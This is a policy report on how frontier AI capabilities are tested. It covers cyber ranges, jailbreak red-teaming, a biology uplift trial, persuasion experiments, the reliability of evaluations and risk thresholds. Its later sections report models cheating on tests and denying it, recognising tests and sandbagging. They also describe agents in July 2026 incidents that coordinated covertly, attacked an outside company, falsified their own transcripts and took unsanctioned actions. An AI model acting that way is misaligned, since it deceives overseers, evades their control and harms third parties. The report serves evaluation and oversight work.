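The twelve successes are informative even though the sample is small. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate below 78% would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve. The range had taken five months to design and build, and AISI had expected it to stay difficult for some time. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

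Several features made the attack easier than a real one. A configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems without having to break in first, so the result is much better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into it. Automated protection was running, but nobody was watching or responding, and AISI had turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer people and forgotten machines to exploit. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do.

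The models also had no internet access, which probably held them back, and AISI thinks that better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. Thesis9 quotes the institute describing the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". The National Cyber Security Centre responded to the findings by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

Testing a model without internet access is safer, but it leaves out part of what a real attacker could do. AISI had paused its most dangerous cyber tests after the July incident involving Mythos 5. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its testing that autumn: tighter control of internet access, monitoring while a test runs, and a review of how it designs tests.

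Another way to add realism is to have models attack real products. In Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, models face mobile devices, databases and hosted software with their normal defences, with no planted flaws or hints about where to look. GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It had a perfect record on Zero Energy, which AISI also considers well defended, most likely because the targets differed. Irregular's included commercial products that large companies have spent years securing, while AISI's was a small new network in which the models had a head start.

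The difference matters because OpenAI also uses the word "hardened" to define its highest danger level for cybersecurity. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out novel attacks on "hardened targets" when given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's decision to place GPT-6.2 Astra at that level, but a tester with a stricter definition of "hardened" might have disagreed.

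### How long the lead over open models lasts

Testing a model with its safeguards disabled is useful even if the company will release it with them in place, because the results show what *open-weight* models may later be able to do. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, so its developer can't enforce safeguards on it. Officials therefore want to know how soon such models will be able to do what the best closed ones do now.

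AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, based on matching each open model with a closed one that had similar results and comparing their release dates. The strongest open model was the Chinese GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On the 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a lag of four months. On the range, The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, trailed by five months on the short tasks and did worse on the range.

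AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and only a few ranges. It made no special effort to bring out the open models' full ability, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar average lag of four months on its general capability index, though that index covers much more than hacking.

The open models were also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was weaker, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude run.

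Defenders can use the lag to prepare. If it stays the same, a hospital has roughly that long to repair its systems after a closed model shows a new ability.

### Expert red-teaming

Red-teamers try to make a model do what its developer has trained it not to do. They may be hackers, biologists or specialists in deceiving chatbots, and they often work for a fixed number of hours with some knowledge of the safeguards. The most valuable find is a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly any harmful request.

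Testers report either the share of harmful requests that succeed or the time experts need to find a jailbreak. AISI's red team, which has used the second measure, found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by late 2025, but the time it needed rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. This is progress in safeguards, since many would-be attackers will give up, but it offers little protection against a patient expert or anyone the expert shares the method with.

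Company figures usually take the first form. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI tested its models with requests for forbidden cyber help that used known kinds of jailbreak. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement is less reassuring if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker making ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky, so this is an illustration, not an estimate for Astra. Still, because repeated attempts can raise the chance of success, a refusal rate should come with the number of attempts allowed.

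Red-teaming can find weaknesses in a model's safeguards, but it cannot prove that there are none. If a team fails after 50 hours, another team, or the same one after 100 hours, may succeed. A jailbreak also doesn't show how much harm the model's answer would allow. Red-teaming matters little for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards altogether. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals just by asking again a few times.

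### Randomised trials in biology

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps a person, which question sets and red-teaming cannot show. Testers randomly assign some participants to use the model and the rest to work without it. Because the two groups are otherwise alike on average, a large enough difference in their results can be attributed to the model.

The study by Hong and colleagues, at the research organisation Active Site, is the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. It ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025 and was not a government test. One of its two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, but the funders had no authority over the design.

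The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, then assigned 77 to work with AI and the internet and 76 to work with the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Participants worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks and 39 sessions. Together, the tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used a harmless stand-in. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

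The main result was the share of people who completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The *risk ratio*, which is the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Roughly speaking, the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

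AI seemed to help more with some of the separate tasks. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, a difference that met the standard. People with AI also finished this task about six days sooner.

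Because so few people completed the whole sequence, the researchers later combined the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this sort 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. The researchers had not originally planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it suggests a modest benefit.

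The trial was too small to settle whether AI made a difference. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants expecting 18.8% of people to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. The work proved much harder, and at the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the models of the time did not turn novices into virologists, but only weak evidence that they had no effect.

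The records also contain possible reasons why the benefit was small. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone do it.

These results come from mid-2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, which are several generations old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and note that newer tools built for biology make far fewer errors with DNA sequences, one of the main things that held their participants back. AISI's findings from late 2025 are another reason for caution. The best models it had tested by then were up to 90% better than human experts at advising on laboratory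 experiments that had gone wrong. However, this was also a test of written advice, and such tests had made models look more useful than they proved in Massachusetts. Repeating the trial with current models would be much more informative than another written test.

The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of making a weapon. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. They studied only novices, so the result is weak evidence about trained scientists, who could recognise a model's mistakes and might gain more from its help.

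### Persuasion experiments

Researchers can study manipulation in the same way and with far more people, because a conversation doesn't require a laboratory. AISI's largest study of persuasion, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the control group's ratings with those of people a model had tried to persuade.

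The average persuasive conversation moved opinions by about nine points, and the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved them by about 16. Conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than a short written message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions about how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, and model size also mattered less than many people had feared. A rule based on training compute could therefore miss a small model trained to persuade. Filling the conversation with facts and figures was the most effective method, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

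A nine-point change on a scale does not mean that nine in a hundred people would change their vote. The participants had agreed to take part and gave the model their attention, which few voters would give to a campaign's chatbot. In a real election, they would also hear from the other side. However, AISI's trends report noted that people increasingly use AI to research political issues, so some voters may already be giving AI the attention that persuasion requires.

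### How close each test comes to the harm

| Test | What testers observe | What still separates it from the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Biology question sets | Correct written advice | A person able to use the advice, materials, practical skill and release |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Single hacking jobs | Planning a whole attack, and any defence |
| METR's time horizon | Long software tasks with checkable answers | Less orderly work, and any tendency to resist control |
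| Zero Energy | A nearly complete attack on a simulated company | Entry from outside, live defenders and real damage |
| Red-teaming | Experts getting past safeguards | What the attacker can do with the answers |
| Biology trial | Novices working with real cells and a harmless virus | Obtaining materials, a dangerous agent and release |
| Persuasion experiments | Changes in real people's stated opinions | Getting voters to listen, rival campaigns and actual votes |

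The persuasion experiments come closest to measuring real harm, because a changed opinion is a large part of that harm. Zero Energy is next, because a criminal who took control of a real company's network in the same way would need only to copy or lock the data, though a security team might stop him first. The biology trial tested laboratory work realistically, but it is a long way from showing that someone could make a weapon, since several of the hardest steps come before and after the part it tested.

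METR's time horizon is the least direct measure of the harm it is supposed to warn of. An AI system that escaped human control would probably need to complete long tasks unaided, but a system also needs that ability to do useful work for a software company.

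## When test results mislead, and how to check them

A test can closely resemble the harm it is meant to measure and still give the wrong score. Some errors make a model look weaker than it is, which leads to missed dangers, while others make it look stronger and lead to false alarms. Most of these errors leave traces in the results, so a careful reader can often tell whether a score is likely to be too high or too low.

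### Weak elicitation

Testers know that a model can do a task once it has completed it, but if the model fails, they may not have brought out its full ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats a model's successes as a lower bound on its capabilities.

Testers usually stop an agent after a set number of steps, a set time or a set amount of text, because long runs are expensive. Until recently, these limits made little difference to the results. According to AISI, many older models lost track of their progress or couldn't recover from mistakes, so letting them run longer mostly raised the cost without raising the success rate.

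A fixed limit on computing underrates the newest models most, which makes progress look slower than it is. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, tested up to 12 frontier models on seven difficult sets of tasks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity, and varied the computing each model could use. The Decoder reported that fixed limits systematically understated what the models could do, and that models needed more text for tasks that would take a human expert longer. The newest models gained most from higher limits.

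The clearest sign that a test understates a model's ability is a score that is still rising when the computing budget runs out. Suppose a model solves 20% of tasks with a budget of 1 million tokens, 35% with 10 million and 50% with 100 million. There is no reason to think its score would stop at 50%. If the scores were 48%, 50% and 50%, more computing would probably not help, although better tools or prompts still might. AISI's *More compute, more capability* criticizes the common practice of reducing an agent's ability to one number, because that number doesn't show how much computing the testers allowed. Publishing scores at several budgets solves most of this problem, but it requires some very long runs.

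### Too few attempts

The cost of long runs also explains why testers often make only ten or 20 attempts. Suppose a model fails a hacking task 20 times out of 20. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is:

(1 − p)^20

This falls to 5% when p is about 14%, so at the usual 95% confidence level, the testers can rule out only success rates above 14%. A serious danger could remain, because an attacker with a 14% success rate would probably succeed within ten attempts.

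Ruling out a success rate of 5% takes 59 failures in a row, and ruling out 1% takes 299. In general, n straight failures rule out rates above about 3/n. Estimates based on a few successes are also imprecise. If the model succeeds twice in 20 attempts, the measured rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. If a rule required action at 20%, officials could not tell from this result whether the model's true rate had reached that threshold.

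All these figures assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real test sets mix easy tasks with hard ones, so repeating a task adds less information than trying a new one. Suppose the 20 attempts consist of four at each of five tasks, and the model either always solves a given task or never does. The repeats then add no information, so the testers have only five useful results, and the upper limit rises from 14% to 45%.

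Statisticians have a correction for less extreme cases. If testers make n attempts in total, with m at each task, and ρ measures how similar the results on one task are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), the attempts are worth about this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.5, the 20 attempts are worth eight, and the upper limit is 31%.

An average can also hide a high success rate on the one task that matters. If a model fails 20 different tasks once each, the 14% limit applies to its average success rate across them. The model might still solve one of those tasks nine times out of ten and have failed it this time by chance. If that task is the attacker's limiting step, the average is a poor measure of the risk.

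Testers therefore usually learn more by spending extra money on new tasks than on repeats, and a report should give the number of both. AISI has released two free tools that help. HiBayES is a statistical method that accounts for how attempts are grouped, and optstop keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops where an estimate is already precise.

### Questions seen in training

Developers train models on much of the public internet, which may include a test's questions and answers. If it does, the score reflects memory as well as ability. For example, if a fifth of the questions were in the training data, and the model gets all of those right but only 60% of the rest, it scores 68%.

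The best-known example of a misleading test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems taken from real projects that was once the standard test of AI coding. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the test had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the marking programs that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The first fault raises scores and the second lowers them, so no simple adjustment could correct the results.

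Testers can suspect that a test has leaked when a model reproduces details of an answer that the question doesn't contain, or when its score drops on newly written questions of the same difficulty. They usually guard against leaks by keeping the questions private and replacing them regularly. Government institutes are well placed to do this, but keeping the questions private also prevents outsiders from checking the test.

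Keeping test questions private doesn't help if a model can find the answers during the test. AISI found that searching the internet for solutions was a common kind of cheating in its cyber tests.

### Tests that are too easy

A test is most informative when a model passes some tasks and fails others. AISI's Zero Energy network never produced that result because it was too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol and too easy for the two Astra models.

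When scores bunch near 100%, a test can no longer rank the best models or show how far their abilities exceed what its hardest task requires, so a perfect score is only a lower bound on ability. Time and cost can still separate the models for a while, as they did for the two Astra models. After that, testers need harder tasks, and they need to start building them before the old ones stop distinguishing between models.

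### Faulty grading

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates, depending almost entirely on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task does not allow. The model did this often, and in one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

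| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. That judgement was reasonable, but it is a weak substitute for an independent test, which is supposed to check both the developer's figures and whether the trend still holds.

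AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder gives the rates as 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4 is about 11% to 18%, so the order of the three OpenAI models may be due to chance. All these rates are minimums because the AI monitor AISI used to find the attempts misses some.

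Cheating did not consistently rise or fall as models became more capable. AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter more. That is mildly encouraging, since developers can change how they train models. But even if the rate of cheating stays constant, it could do more damage as models get better at it.

Asking a model whether it cheated on a test is a poor way to find out. When AISI asked, models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left out the cheating too. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

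The more reliable remedy is to read the transcript, the full record of what the model did. AISI points out that a pass rate shows what a model achieved but not how, and that agent tests depend on a lot of software that may contain bugs. A model that fails because a tool crashed gets the same mark as one that lacks the skill. AISI checks the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand and knows of no cheating that has inflated them, though its checks could have missed some.

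Testers can also include a task they know is impossible, because any pass must then come from cheating or a broken grader. They should do this only in a well-sealed environment, because AISI has good reason to think that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. When another AI model grades the answers, human experts can grade a sample of them to see how often the two agree.

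### Models that recognise a test

Capability scores are also less reliable if a model can detect that it is being tested, and tests of behaviour are affected even more. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment and showed considerable awareness of its situation. In April 2026, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sealed environment on its research platform to see what the agent could learn. Despite countermeasures, OpenClaw identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

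A model that can tell it is being tested might behave well only while being watched. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models recognising the test, and a falling rate of misbehaviour fits both explanations.

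METR was partly reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's visible faults, because OpenAI had detected and reported them and would probably have noticed worse ones. If future models show far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to evade detection. One objection is that good and bad results would then both be grounds for concern. METR answers that testing before release cannot settle the matter, and that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to check whether its monitoring still works.

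Testers can remove the cues that show a model it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. They can also compare test results with records of ordinary use. If the model breaks rules more often in ordinary use than in tests, the tests are probably too easy to recognise.

Deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*, is the same problem applied to ability. A model that hid its skill at hacking could pass as safe. In December 2025, AISI published the results of a game that tested ten ways to detect sandbagging. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team tried to identify which ones did.

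The second team could not do so reliably. Further training on the task restored the hidden ability, even from a single correct example, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. This matters less for a safety test, because officials mainly need to know the full ability, whatever had hidden it. However, testers must be able to train the model, which ordinary access does not allow. The game also used models that people had trained to underperform, so it is not evidence that commercial models hold back.

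### The gap between test and world

A test can work as designed and still give a result that doesn't hold in the real world. The biology trial in Massachusetts, for example, found much less benefit from AI than written tests had suggested. Disagreement between a cheap test and a realistic one is the best sign of this problem and the best way to correct for it, because a small realistic trial can show how far to trust the cheap test.

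*When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from Britain's science department (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes a similar case for cyber defence. It describes trying frontier models in the government's own defensive work, because artificial environments give only a limited understanding of how models perform in real ones. Nobody can responsibly test attack skills on real victims in the same way, though two organisations came close to doing so by accident in July 2026.

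### The failures of July 2026

On 8 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to exploit known software flaws. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company outside the test that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

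The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received a task with no solution. ExploitGym included these tasks by accident, because its developers had not realised that some of the flaws were impossible to exploit. Failing one of these tasks is not evidence about a model's ability, and any pass would have been false.

The agents' attempts also violated the independence assumption behind the statistics above. By pooling their work, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some ran experiments that could have made them fail their own task. Any score would have measured the group, which nobody had set out to test.

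Even the transcripts were not fully reliable. Agents had researched ways to alter their own records because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them. METR found false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. Testers rely mainly on transcripts to catch faulty grading, so they now need a second record that the agent can't access.

The size of the incident also limited the investigation. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR thinks a small fraction of the relevant activity is missing from its data. The broad findings rest on a lot of evidence, but the exact counts may be somewhat inaccurate.

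AISI's own incident came to light on 28 July. Agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions across ten test runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 35 for Sol (3%) and none of the 44 runs with the other five models.

Even the 21% is hard to interpret. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so these runs were not independent either. In several runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond its task, but some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, and AISI can't yet say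 how far the model believed it was in a fictional scenario. The incident shows that the behaviour is possible, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of how often it would occur elsewhere.

The evaluation had no monitoring of its own, so the activity continued from 25 July until AISI's general security monitoring caught it. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases only an alert person had prevented it. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told Muncaster that detecting such incidents afterwards would not be enough (*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, 2026).

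AISI had some warning. Its 21 July post on cheating described an earlier test that staff had set up wrongly, making it impossible to complete. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. AISI strengthened its systems afterwards, but the July tests again combined a faulty task with open internet access. AISI says it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

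After pausing its riskiest cyber tests, AISI worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on security and resumed most testing about two months later. Staff must now justify internet access for each test, monitors can block an action as it happens, and AISI checks that the intended route to a solution works. It also began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

WDEZ reported that Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, blamed a misconfigured outside test environment, and stopped external cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks. Such pauses are sensible, but development continues while testing is paused. At METR's estimated rate, time horizons grow by nearly half in two months.

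Safer tests can also be less realistic. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a move to offline environments for training and evaluating its frontier models, and CyberScoop reported that the company would review outside testers' requests for internet access. In September, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for unsanctioned attacks in a world simulated entirely by language models, so no real person or computer was at risk. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. The comparison is probably sound because all three models faced the same kind of simulation, but the attack rate may not carry over to real networks, particularly if a model can tell that its surroundings are artificial.

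AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that newer models are generally harder to oversee, so monitoring will have to improve just to keep pace with them.

### Judging an evaluation report

Most readers of an evaluation can't rerun it, so they have to judge whether the evaluators were free to report what they found. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. METR also warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

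Similar limits applied to the Hugging Face investigation. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR believes the report is missing nothing important beyond the redactions it mentions. It also admits that, while editing, it considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but an evaluator with a legal right of access would not have to consider that risk.

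In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance to make these differences visible. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company provides. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more private information and examines the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. They also want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, which could happen within days for a frequently updated model.

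Replication is rarer still, because few outsiders have the same access, tasks and version of a model. Joint work is more common. In July, for example, AISI and CAISI published a shared assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Two institutes can catch each other's mistakes, but their joint work is a replication only if each team reaches its own result before they compare.

Officials can use the following checklist to assess an evaluation report. A report that does badly on one row may still be useful if readers know whether the fault is likely to raise or lower the result.

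| Check | Good signs | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation effort | Scores at several budgets that level off; suitable tools and prompts; safeguards disabled if the aim is to measure ability | One small budget, or a score still rising when it ran out |
| Number of runs | The number of tasks and of attempts at each, with intervals that allow for unequal difficulty | A bare percentage, or "the model failed" with no count |
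| Baselines | Results on the same tasks for people without the model, people with a search engine, or an older model | No comparison, or one with people who had less time or worse tools |
| Independence | Testers who chose their own methods and could publish without the developer's approval | A developer that set the scope, supplied key data or could block conclusions |
| Replication | A second team that reached a similar result separately on the same version of the model | A single team, undisclosed methods, or a model that has changed since the test |

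## Setting thresholds and deciding how much evidence is enough

Even with a perfectly reliable test, officials must still decide which result should make them act. That decision depends on how much harm society will accept, how quickly anyone can respond and what the response would cost. AI companies have mostly made these choices themselves, and Stelling and colleagues found that they seldom expressed them in numbers.

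### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

A risk threshold limits harm directly. In the British nuclear industry, for example, a member of the public's yearly risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A capability threshold instead limits something easier to observe, such as a model's success rate at breaking into test networks.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are sounder in principle than capability thresholds. Deaths and financial losses mean the same thing whether they come from hacking or biology, so a government can set one limit for both. If it instead set separate limits on a model's hacking and biology scores, it might accept ten times as much danger from one as from the other without noticing. Setting a risk limit in advance also makes it harder for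 a company to rationalize the risk once a model is ready to sell.

Nobody can estimate these risks well, because there have been few incidents and no single organisation has all the relevant information. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about attackers and society's weak points. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, and relying on the capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model.

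Their method has three steps, shown here with invented figures.

1. Set the risk threshold. A government decides that no new model may raise the yearly chance of a £1 billion cyberattack by more than one percentage point.
2. Build a *risk model*, which maps the routes from a model's abilities to the harm. Analysts consider who would attempt such an attack, what they lack and how well the targets defend themselves.
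3. Use the risk model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold.

Suppose the analysts produce these estimates:

| Share of test attacks that succeed | Estimated rise in the yearly chance of a £1 billion attack |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 points |
| 40% | 0.5 points |
| 60% | 1.4 points |
| 80% | 3.0 points |

The one-point limit falls between success rates of 40% and 60%, so a cautious government would set the capability threshold at 40%. Any developer whose model reached that score would have to add safeguards. Testers would then need only each new model's score, and nobody would have to estimate the risk again.

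The right-hand column is the weak part. If the true risks were three times the estimates, a model that scored 40% would add 1.5 points, and the threshold would be too lenient. Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the figures, or that companies ask separate assessors about separate stages of an attack, so that no assessor can manipulate the total. Until estimates improve, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

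The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that capability thresholds are the most common kind in company frameworks and called them an effective compromise between compute, which is easy to measure, and risk, which is what matters. But a company that skips the first two steps cannot show that its capability threshold keeps the risk low. Koessler and colleagues noted that companies seemed to consider whether an ability could cause great harm but neglect how likely that harm was. Neglecting likelihood can also make a threshold too strict, for instance if the people who want to misuse the model can't get access to it.

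### How much risk is acceptable

Regulators in other industries disagree on how much risk is acceptable. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly chance they accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. An AI regulator could therefore find precedents for very different limits.

A regulator could set a threshold for AI risk by weighing costs and benefits, as maritime regulators do. They used airlines' revenue to estimate how much benefit aviation produces for each death it risks, then applied the same ratio to shipping. This method would be less convincing for AI, because a scientific discovery made with AI may be worth far more than the developer earns from it.

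The scope of a risk limit matters as much as the number. American regulators used to allow rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which was about the same as the three earlier limits combined. If an AI regulator divided cyberattacks into ten scenarios and allowed one percentage point of risk for each, it would allow nearly ten points in total.

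The OECD's *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in the autumn of 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They firmly opposed letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed letting governments do so alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include both, along with academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

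The experts' average response was exactly zero on whether a model that exceeds a risk threshold should automatically stay off the market. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to doubts about the risk estimates. Experts gave only moderate support (0.54) to Koessler and colleagues' proposal to base capability thresholds on risk thresholds, and those from private companies were on average slightly against it.

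The survey is a rough guide. Fewer than half of the invited experts took part, and nobody asked the participants whether thresholds were a good idea. Some experts' views may also have changed after two years of new models.

The OECD and AISI discussed the same problems with regulators, companies and people from the nuclear and aviation industries in a session at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that some participants doubted AI could have limits as precise as aviation's, because AI systems are new, constantly changing and usable for almost anything. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. That is a fair reply to the point about novelty, but it doesn't address the range of uses, since a reactor has one main purpose and a limited number of ways to fail.

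### Choosing a baseline

The one-point limit in the example above applies to marginal risk, the risk a model adds. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer limits on marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, and they want the increase stated in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more additional deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

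The effect of a limit on how much a new AI model may increase risk depends on what the increase is measured from. Suppose the yearly chance of some attack was 1% before AI, is 3% with the models already on sale, and would be 3.5% after a new release. Compared with a world without AI, the risk would be 2.5 percentage points higher, which exceeds a one-point limit. Compared with the present, the new model would add only half a point, so it would pass. Ten such releases could each pass this way and together add five points.

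Counting rivals' future models would be even more lenient. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly because it expected the others to do so. Some companies, including Meta, use a very demanding version of marginal risk, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as a threshold met only if a model could "uniquely enable" a disaster. If two companies release equally dangerous models, neither model meets that threshold, because the other could enable the same disaster.

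There is a good argument for a moving baseline. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, restricting a new one will inconvenience customers without protecting anyone. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies this argument to theft by exempting a company from securing a model against thieves if anyone can download a more capable one.

Using both baselines is probably best. Comparing a model with what is already available shows whether restricting that model would help. Comparing current risk with the risk at a fixed date, such as the start of 2023, shows how far the total has risen, and a government could respond with better defences even when no single developer is to blame.

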